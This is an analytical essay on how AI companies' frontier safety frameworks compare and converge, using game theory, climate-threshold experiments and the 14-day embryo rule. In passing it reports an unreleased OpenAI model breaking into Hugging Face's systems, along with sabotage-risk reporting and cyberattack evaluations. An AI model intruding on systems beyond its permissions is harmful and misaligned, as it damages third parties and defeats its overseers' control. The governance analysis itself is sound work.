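Forecasters disagreed about *AI 2027* from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write its timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other authors expected. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened the case for that view, but they haven't settled the disagreement.

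*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's 80% time horizon with figures OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, an estimate based on METR's trend was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures were about 12 and nine minutes. Naam concludes that benchmarks favor tidy tasks and that forecasts built on them are badly misleading. He had little data from Anthropic, which could be further ahead, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

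Others accept that AI will transform research but expect it to take longer. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI as much as Kokotajlo does, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not.

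A gap like this can prevent coordination even among developers that want it. Suppose two developers would each slow down if they believed Kokotajlo but not if they believed Erdil, and each thinks its rival is equally likely to believe either one. Each is then only 50% sure that the other will slow down. Slowing down in the original assurance game requires more confidence than that, so both go fast even if both privately agree with Kokotajlo.

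A public dispute also lets any company that wants to continue cite a respected skeptic as an excuse, and its rivals know this in advance. Developers can't coordinate around a date if each can defend a different one, and there is much room for honest disagreement. A METR author has shown that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures model can move the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

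Some actions don't depend on who is right about the date of an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a workable plan either way, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may be necessary. Naam wants Anthropic and other developers to match OpenAI in publishing data on how AI performs inside their companies. Developers could publish this data now whether they expect an explosion next year or in 2040, although Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies will withhold the figures that would help their rivals most.

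## How far company safety frameworks have converged, and why

AI developers disagree about when AI will automate its own research, but their published safety frameworks look much alike, though more in their structure than in the thresholds they set. If rivals settled on the same kind of policy without an agreement, a focal point might be the reason, but advisers, governments or copying could also explain it.

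### The common form

A typical framework is a set of if-then rules, which a company applies in roughly this order:

1. It names the severe risks it will watch for, such as help with biological weapons.
2. It sets one or more capability thresholds for each risk.
3. It tests its models during development and before release, and tries to bring out their full abilities.
4. When a model nears or crosses a threshold, it adds safeguards against theft of the model weights and against misuse by customers.
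5. If the safeguards aren't good enough, it holds back the release or stops development.
6. It gives somebody inside or outside the company the job of checking that it follows the policy.

In December 2025 METR compared twelve policies and counted how many contained each element.

| Element | Policies that have it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
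| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out full abilities | 7 |

Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Every company promised safeguards and some form of oversight, but a third did not say when they would halt development.

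*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still used METR's counts in July 2026 when it compared the frameworks of the three leading developers. One of METR's entries was out of date by then. METR had counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic has since replaced that version's promise to pause with narrower promises that depend on its rivals. A new count of halting conditions could be lower, depending on whether it included such promises.

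The policies also differ in the risks they cover. Of the twelve on METR's list, eleven mention biological or chemical weapons, but only six mention automated AI research. The other six companies have no published threshold for automated AI research, even though the industry often discusses it.

None of the twelve companies is Chinese. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed an international pledge in 2024 to publish a framework, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published one in 2025. METR tests models from DeepSeek and the developer of Kimi alongside American ones, but its list includes neither company. An American developer could not use the list to find out when these rivals would stop.

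### Where the thresholds match and where they don't

The table paraphrases the thresholds of the three leading American developers. Google has since issued a 2026 edition of its framework, so some of the wording may have changed.

| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats |
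| Biological and chemical weapons, higher level | Replaces the rare experts that a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | None | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does all the engineering without human help |
| Cyberattacks, lower level | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against fairly well-defended targets |
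| Cyberattacks, higher level | None | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Automated AI research, lower level | None | Substantially speeds up AI progress | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
| Automated AI research, higher level | Could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles in speed | Can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times faster |

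The companies' frameworks match most closely at the lower level for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI use almost the same words to describe the person they are worried about, someone with a basic technical background, while Google DeepMind looks at the attacker's resources and the likely harm. The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For its higher level, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

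The frameworks differ most on cyber risk. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's lower threshold and Google's only threshold describe roughly the same harm. But a model could reach one and not the other, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google's on how much harm it would add. For example, a model that can automate attacks might add little harm if very few people can use it. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its framework mentioned the danger but put off setting a threshold for it, and version 3.0 left it out.

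OpenAI's higher cyber threshold, which it calls "Critical", has no counterpart at Google or Anthropic. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach this threshold. Neither rival had a matching threshold with a planned response in case its own model became equally dangerous.

All three companies have a threshold for automated research, but they set it at different levels. Anthropic's is a doubling of the speed of progress, while OpenAI's is a fivefold increase that lasts "several months". In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, so AI advances by a factor of 9. At double speed, it would advance by a factor of 81 (9²) in a year. At five times the normal speed, it would advance by a factor of about 59,000 (9⁵) if the pace lasted a full year.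 If two companies had identical models and AI's effect on the speed of research doubled every year, the company with Anthropic's threshold would reach it about 16 months before the company with OpenAI's.

The online post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that a fivefold speedup is too permissive a limit and that nobody could measure it. OpenAI has not defined how large an improvement counts as a new generation of models, or how many months "several" means. The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body.

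The planned actions also differ, so the same event could stop development at OpenAI but lead mainly to reports and security projects at Anthropic. If an OpenAI model reaches the Critical level for research, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another online analysis, notes that the 2025 version left those safeguards unspecified. At its own threshold, Anthropic plans to log all important AI development activity inside the company, fund ambitious security research, and publish risk reports for outsiders to review. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels.

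The frameworks have also diverged in some respects. Anthropic's thresholds used to cover nuclear and radiological weapons, as Google's do, but the current ones name only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI watches for nuclear and radiological risks without setting a threshold for them. It dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, while Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework included harmful manipulation. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk.

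### Safeguards that depend on rivals

All three companies have written that the effectiveness or strictness of their safeguards depends on their competitors. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", as Anterola and colleagues note. This explains why Google would like its rivals to be careful, but not what Google will do if they aren't.

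OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a careless rival releases a dangerous model, was a large change on paper. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had released something similar, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. In the assurance game, a company with such a clause loses less by starting out careful, because it can change course if it guessed wrong about its rival. But if several companies have such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards.

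Anthropic made the biggest change. It described version 2.2 of its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. Since February 2026, Anthropic has said of the measures it recommends for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay highly capable models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, only in certain competitive situations.

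| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it does |
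| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes the case that worries people most about an AI race. Anthropic reasons that stopping alone would do little good in that case. The same is true for the careful developer facing a fast rival in the assurance game.

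Suppose two evenly matched developers both adopted this policy. Each would be committed to being careful if it had strong evidence that the other was, but neither would be committed to anything if each saw the other being careless. Both outcomes are consistent with the policy, just as both are equilibria of the assurance game, so the developers would still need a way to reach the better one. A third developer with a highly capable model could block that outcome by keeping its safety measures secret, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor with such a model.

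The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use competition as an excuse. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. If that argument played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, must approve the risk report.

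*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. That reaction matters for coordination even if it is unfair, because a rival that no longer believes Anthropic's promises has less reason to be careful.

### How good the frameworks are, and whether companies keep to them

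Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, for a total of 54%. If the twelve frameworks had identical contents, this combined score would equal the median, so the gap of 36 percentage points between the two roughly measures how far the frameworks are from converging.

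| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but copying would help less with risk analysis, where even their best practices combined would score poorly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many of the policies describe pauses with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which makes it hard for a rival to predict what a company will do.

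These scores have limits. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, chose a standard that mature industries took decades to reach. They checked only whether commitments were present, not whether the commitments were good or whether companies kept them. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

Evidence on whether companies keep their commitments comes mostly from the companies themselves. In a public log, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its safety policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of its evaluations, and not designed the tests in one area to give the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also removed the fixed margin, because its methods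 couldn't yet predict one with confidence. Both reasons may well be sound, but a rival could also conclude that Anthropic loosens rules it has trouble following.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework dropped that threshold. The change may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which overlapped with the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic revised the framework four more times by July, and two of those revisions changed the definition of automated research. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2.

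*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its remaining threshold, the one for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the company's policy counts expected speedups as well as observed ones. But a developer waiting for Anthropic to reach the milestone would have had trouble knowing which statement to act on. At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

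Anthropic has kept some of its newer promises. It committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, about six months after the first. METR then reviewed the section on automated research, although the policy required an outside review only for models past the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also met one of its goals almost three months early by developing a better method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons.

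OpenAI faced the harder test in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, its framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Many other projects related to Astra or to cyberattacks stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

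This is the clearest case of a published threshold coming before a costly delay, but OpenAI also had a separate reason to slow down, because another of its unreleased models had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework calls for a halt, but OpenAI paused only part of its work. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, so its rivals couldn't be sure that the same threshold would lead to the same response again. Its capacity to enforce the policy is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, while OpenAI says the team still exists.

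### Why the frameworks look alike

Four explanations could account for the resemblance. Each would leave somewhat different traces in the dates and texts.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A common template and adviser | The same structure and vocabulary, spreading from METR |
| Outside requirements | New policies near official deadlines, with contents that follow the official text |
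| Imitation and competition for staff | Practices that appear at one company and later at others, and that mostly get stricter |
| A focal point | Rivals choosing the same thresholds because each expects the others to, and changing them together |

METR's influence would explain the frameworks' similar structure well. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. According to METR's *Published company policies*, it has written example frameworks and offers to help developers with their own. But a template from METR doesn't explain why one company's limit is a twofold speedup and another's is fivefold, or why most companies waited to publish. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies.

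Outside requirements explain the timing better. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. Under the Seoul commitments, each company was to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, but could choose the level itself. This was likely to produce policies with the same parts but different limits. The pressure did not work on every company, as METR could list only twelve policies from the twenty signatories at the end of 2025.

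Laws then made frameworks harder to abandon. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one it has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and to comply with it. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as one. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The first frameworks are older than these laws, so the laws can't have caused them.

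The laws have not made the companies agree on how severe a catastrophe must be. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the threshold at harm to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is at least 40 times as many people and 200 times as much money. OpenAI wrote its definition before either law passed, but Anthropic chose not to adopt the legal definition in its 2026 policy and addresses it in separate documents.

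A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises could encourage them to promise less. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave a different reason, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the law was the cause.

The best-documented reason for the convergence is that rival companies read one another's policies and borrow from them. Anthropic introduced two kinds of internal report in October 2024, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. OpenAI adopted both in April 2025 and acknowledged in a footnote that they parallel Anthropic's. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing risks.

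In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to speed up convergence through a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, since it justifies building a technology he considers dangerous, and he doesn't name a company that changed its policy in this way. Still, the mechanism is plausible. It changes payoffs, because a company that ignores a popular practice loses staff, so it would work even if no company cared about matching its rivals.

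The explanations for convergence are hard to separate, as a recent example shows. In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement on November 16. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but a White House accord had also recommended such steps, and METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI chose.

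The use of reports and outside evaluators has spread, but OpenAI's promise not to release risky models and Anthropic's promise to act alone have both weakened. If the race to the top were the main force, commitments should mostly get stricter. Competition for staff may be strong enough to spread practices that burden a company relatively little, but too weak to protect a promise that could make it fall behind its competitors.

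A focal point should be easiest to see in the companies' thresholds, but there is little evidence of one there. When Anthropic dropped its cyber category, OpenAI and Google kept theirs. OpenAI credits rivals in its footnotes for procedures and criteria, but not for its thresholds. In a coordination game, a company would lose something by having a different threshold from its rivals, and it isn't obvious that this happens here. The clauses about competitors come closest to showing such a loss, but they concern the strength of rivals' safeguards, not whether their thresholds match.

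The lower biological threshold is the best candidate for a focal point. Anthropic and OpenAI both single out amateurs with basic technical training, and Microsoft has a similar level for people with a scientific education. The difference between an expert and an amateur is one of kind, like the difference between using poison gas in war and not using it, so it stands out in a way that no particular speedup does. For automated research, Anthropic and OpenAI had to choose a number on a continuous scale, and Anthropic chose a twofold speedup while OpenAI chose a fivefold one. The companies could also have taken the amateur threshold from the same advisers, or reached it separately because amateurs far outnumber experts.

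## What makes a risk threshold precise enough to coordinate on

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the amateur weapon-maker they worry about in almost the same words, but they could still disagree about whether a particular model would help such a person. To act together, rivals need a threshold they can all check. They also need a reason to stop there, and the best one would be knowing that going slightly past it would cause disaster.

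### How a known danger changes the game

A prisoner's dilemma can become a coordination game if everyone knows exactly how much restraint will prevent a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common project, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group.

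With only these rules, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a cheap chip costs its buyer more than the €0.05 it pays back, though it is worth €0.50 to the group. The researchers then added a disaster in which every player would lose €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips.

Suppose the other nine players contribute 15 chips each. A player who also contributes 15 spends €6, receives €7.50 from the project and ends with €12.50. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips saves €5 but causes the disaster, and ends with €2.25. Nobody gains by cutting back, so 15 chips each is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing, because one player can't reach 150 alone. Each player then loses €4, taken from a separate allowance.

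Uncertainty about the line removes the better equilibrium. In another version of the game, a computerized wheel picked a line between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. Each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05, each of the ten players gains €0.20, or €2 in total. The group would therefore be best off buying 200 chips, but no player wants to buy the expensive ones, which cost €1 each and return only €0.20 to the buyer.

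The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. When they knew the threshold, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, nine groups were sure to suffer the loss and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. When the uncertainty was instead about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20 per player, all ten groups avoided it.

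Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, neither of which was binding. Groups that didn't know where the threshold was proposed higher targets than groups that did (166 chips on average, compared with 152), but contributed about half as much (77 compared with 151). An ambitious target is therefore poor evidence that a group will act on it.

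### How much uncertainty is too much

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of w chips, each chip in that range lowers the risk by 1/w. An expensive chip is then worth buying if 15/w + 0.05 is at least 1, so w can be at most about 15.8.

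They added three ranges to the two they had already tested, with 100 new students for each.

| Where the line could be | Chips needed for safety | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
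| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range grew from 10 chips to 20, consistent with the prediction that it would collapse at 15.8. None of the groups with a range of 140 to 160 reached even 140.

The groups whose threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips did fairly well despite having no obvious focal point. When the threshold was 150, an equal share was 15 chips, and 56% of players contributed that amount. But ten players can't divide 155 chips equally, so some had to give more than others. Four groups still made themselves completely safe, and the other six reduced their risk.

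The same arithmetic could apply to AI developers. Suppose a disaster would cost each developer $100 billion, and a month of safety work costs the developer that does it $5 billion. If the total work needed to prevent the disaster is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 30 months, each month within that range cuts the risk by ten percentage points. That is worth $10 billion to the developer, so it does the work. If the range is 10 to 50 months, each month within it cuts the risk by only 2.5 points, which is worth $2.5 billion, and no developer wants to pay for it.

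Real developers are probably in the second position or a worse one, since experts disagree by more than a decade about when AI will fully automate its own research, and nobody knows how much safety work will be enough. Unlike the students, developers also differ in size and in what they would lose. But they can watch one another and adjust, while the students contributed only once.

A company can set itself an exact threshold, such as a score of 80% on some test. But that doesn't mean disaster begins at 80%, so the threshold lacks the threat that kept the successful groups cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest creating a different penalty when the natural one is too uncertain. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. For AI, governments or large customers could refuse to buy from a developer that crossed an agreed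 line without the agreed safeguards. The developer would then know exactly when it would start losing sales, even if nobody knew what level of capability was dangerous.

### A limit that everyone can count to

Scientists who study human embryos have kept to an exact limit without knowing of any disaster that exceeding it would cause. Under the 14-day rule, they don't grow an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization.

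An American advisory board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, a year after the birth of the first test-tube baby. In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes it as a compromise between people who wanted to ban research on embryos and people who wanted to allow it for as long as scientists could keep the embryos alive. The committee considered stopping on day 5, when an embryo starts to implant in the womb, or on day 11, when it finishes. The biologist Anne McLaren suggested day 14 because a visible band of cells called the primitive streak appears around then. The streak is a precursor of the brain and spinal cord, and an embryo can no longer split into twins after it appears.

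People can agree on a threshold without agreeing on the reason for it. The American board had chosen the same 14-day limit for a different reason. According to *The 14 Day Embryo Rule*, the board was influenced by the idea that implantation is generally complete after two weeks.

Critics called the 14-day limit on human embryo research arbitrary, because an embryo on day 13 hardly differs from one on day 15. Warnock accepted that the committee could have chosen a slightly different number. But she said that a workable law needed a fixed one, and that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in Michael Cook's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*).

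The British law forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that the timing of this event is potentially ambiguous, so the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest. Scientists and inspectors can then check the date instead of arguing about whether the streak is visible.

Britain made it a crime in 1990 to grow human embryos past the 14-day limit (Warnock 2017). Canada, South Korea and Sweden also put the limit into law, and Cavaliere counts more than a dozen countries with such laws. Some others, including Germany and Italy, ban research on human embryos altogether. The United States has no federal law against growing embryos for longer with private money. Yet Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, found that scientists seemed to respect the limit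 whether or not it was law in their country. In 2016, a British team and an American team independently kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, far longer than anyone had before, and both stopped in time to respect the limit. The American team's restraint is the better evidence that the norm itself had some force, because no federal law required it.

For its first three decades, however, the rule barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about a week. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) quotes a 1983 briefing paper that warned the committee that "a breakthrough in technology" could overturn the rationale for a cutoff.

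The international norm loosened in 2021, five years after the breakthrough. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which writes guidelines for scientists worldwide, removed embryo experiments beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, according to The Hastings Center. Scientific American reported that one of the scientists behind the change expected tougher reviews for longer experiments, and that the guidelines also called for public comment. Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021) objected in a letter to *Nature*, *ISSCR: grave omission of age limit for embryo research*, that the society had not proposed a new limit.

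There was also no obvious new limit to propose. Matthews and colleagues mentioned 28 days and the closing of the neural tube (which becomes the brain and spinal cord) as possibilities, but found no agreement on either. Schelling had pointed to the same problem in limited wars. The British law proved harder to loosen than the society's guidelines. Devaney (2025) confirmed in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* that the law was still a strict ban in November 2025, though her working group was reviewing the arguments.

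AI developers may likewise find it easiest to agree on a threshold that none of them can reach yet. Their agreement would be weak evidence that they will keep to it once it restricts them. They also have less time to get used to a threshold than embryo scientists, who had about 30 years before their limit restricted their work. Matthews and colleagues think that limit may have lasted partly because committees developed it openly. The American board held eleven public hearings and reviewed more than 2,000 documents from the public, whereas AI companies mostly wrote their own thresholds.

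### Measuring misuse by expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want to replace these separate thresholds with a common minimum that every company would accept and measure in the same way. Any company could still set stricter thresholds.

For misuse, such as cyberattacks, they estimate how much harm a model would add in a year:

added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI).

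They then multiply the result by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. This number is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower if access is restricted, and can be higher if anyone can download the model's weights.

Suppose criminals attempt some crime 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of harm, for a total of $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate to 1.5%, the total becomes $30 million, so the model adds $10 million. If the company restricts access in a way that cuts the added harm to 30% of that amount, the model adds $3 million. A limit of $5 million in added harm per year would therefore rule out public access to this model but allow the restricted release.

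Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cybercrime, starting from an estimate that it does about $500 billion of harm a year without AI. They considered a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Who can use the model | Estimated harm it adds per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
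| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's law. The comparison is rough because the law refers to a single incident, while the estimates add up many small crimes over a year. To bring the exposure from public access below $1 billion, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of it.

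The dollar figures poorly distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack used as a test would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm with public access, because most of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. A $1 billion limit would rule out public access to both models.

Anterola and colleagues therefore use a test result as the trigger instead of a dollar figure. Under their lowest cyber floor, a company must add safeguards when its model completes an entire simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did it in two of ten trials, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Of the two companies, only OpenAI had a cyber threshold, but the common floor would have applied to both.

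Anterola and colleagues set the floor at the step from no successes to some because, like Schelling's "no gas", it is harder to dispute than a particular level, such as a 5% success rate. But a single success is enough to cross the floor, so the result depends on how many times the tester tries. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of crossing in 10 trials and a 92% chance in 50. A bigger computing budget also makes success more likely. The floor is therefore precise only if every company uses the same budget, number of trials and test setup, which is why they want all of these fixed in advance.

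The leading models have already passed this minimum level, so developers can't use it to decide when to take the next precaution. The proposal includes higher levels for finding real software flaws and for breaking into well-defended systems without human help.

### A speed limit for automated research

Nobody has any record of the harm that automated AI research does, so Anterola and colleagues look for a jump in the speed of progress instead. Their method has three steps:

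1. Measure each model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.
2. Fit a trend line to the company's scores over a fixed period in the past, such as 2024.
3. Compare the company's latest rate of improvement with that trend.

A company crosses the proposed floor if a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. The trend has to be measured over a fixed period, because a trend that included recent models would rise with them and hide the acceleration.

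Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year set by two older Claude models released about a year apart. This was well short of the fivefold floor, which Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline had been half as high, progress would have been 5.3 times as fast as the baseline, and Mythos Preview would have crossed the floor with the same score.

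The floor is meant to suit both Anthropic's threshold, a twofold speedup in progress, and OpenAI's, a fivefold speedup that lasts "several months". A year at double speed produces two years of progress, one more than usual. Three months at five times the usual speed produce 15 months of progress, also a year more than usual. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the two thresholds can be equivalent if "several" means three. They use OpenAI's version because a model would need more advanced abilities to trigger it, which makes it less demanding for companies.

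That equivalence fails if the acceleration is slower but lasts longer. A company that moved at four times the normal speed for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times what either threshold describes, without crossing the floor. A rule that also counted the total extra progress would cover this case.

The test also detects acceleration late. The latest jump in scores reflects research done before the latest model could help, so progress may already be faster by the time anyone measures it. Release dates can mislead too, because a company could delay releasing a model to make its progress look slower. Outside auditors would need to know when the model first became available inside the company.

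A jump could also have another cause, such as more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress might deserve extra precautions whatever caused it, since it gives society less time to prepare for other dangers. Ignoring the cause would make the floor easier to apply, but the floor would no longer measure automated research in particular.

### Why biological weapons get no number

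The companies' wording agrees most closely on biological weapons, yet Anterola and colleagues could not find a defensible number for them. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to compare their estimates with surveys and police reports. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can still estimate these quantities, but they have no outcomes to check them against.

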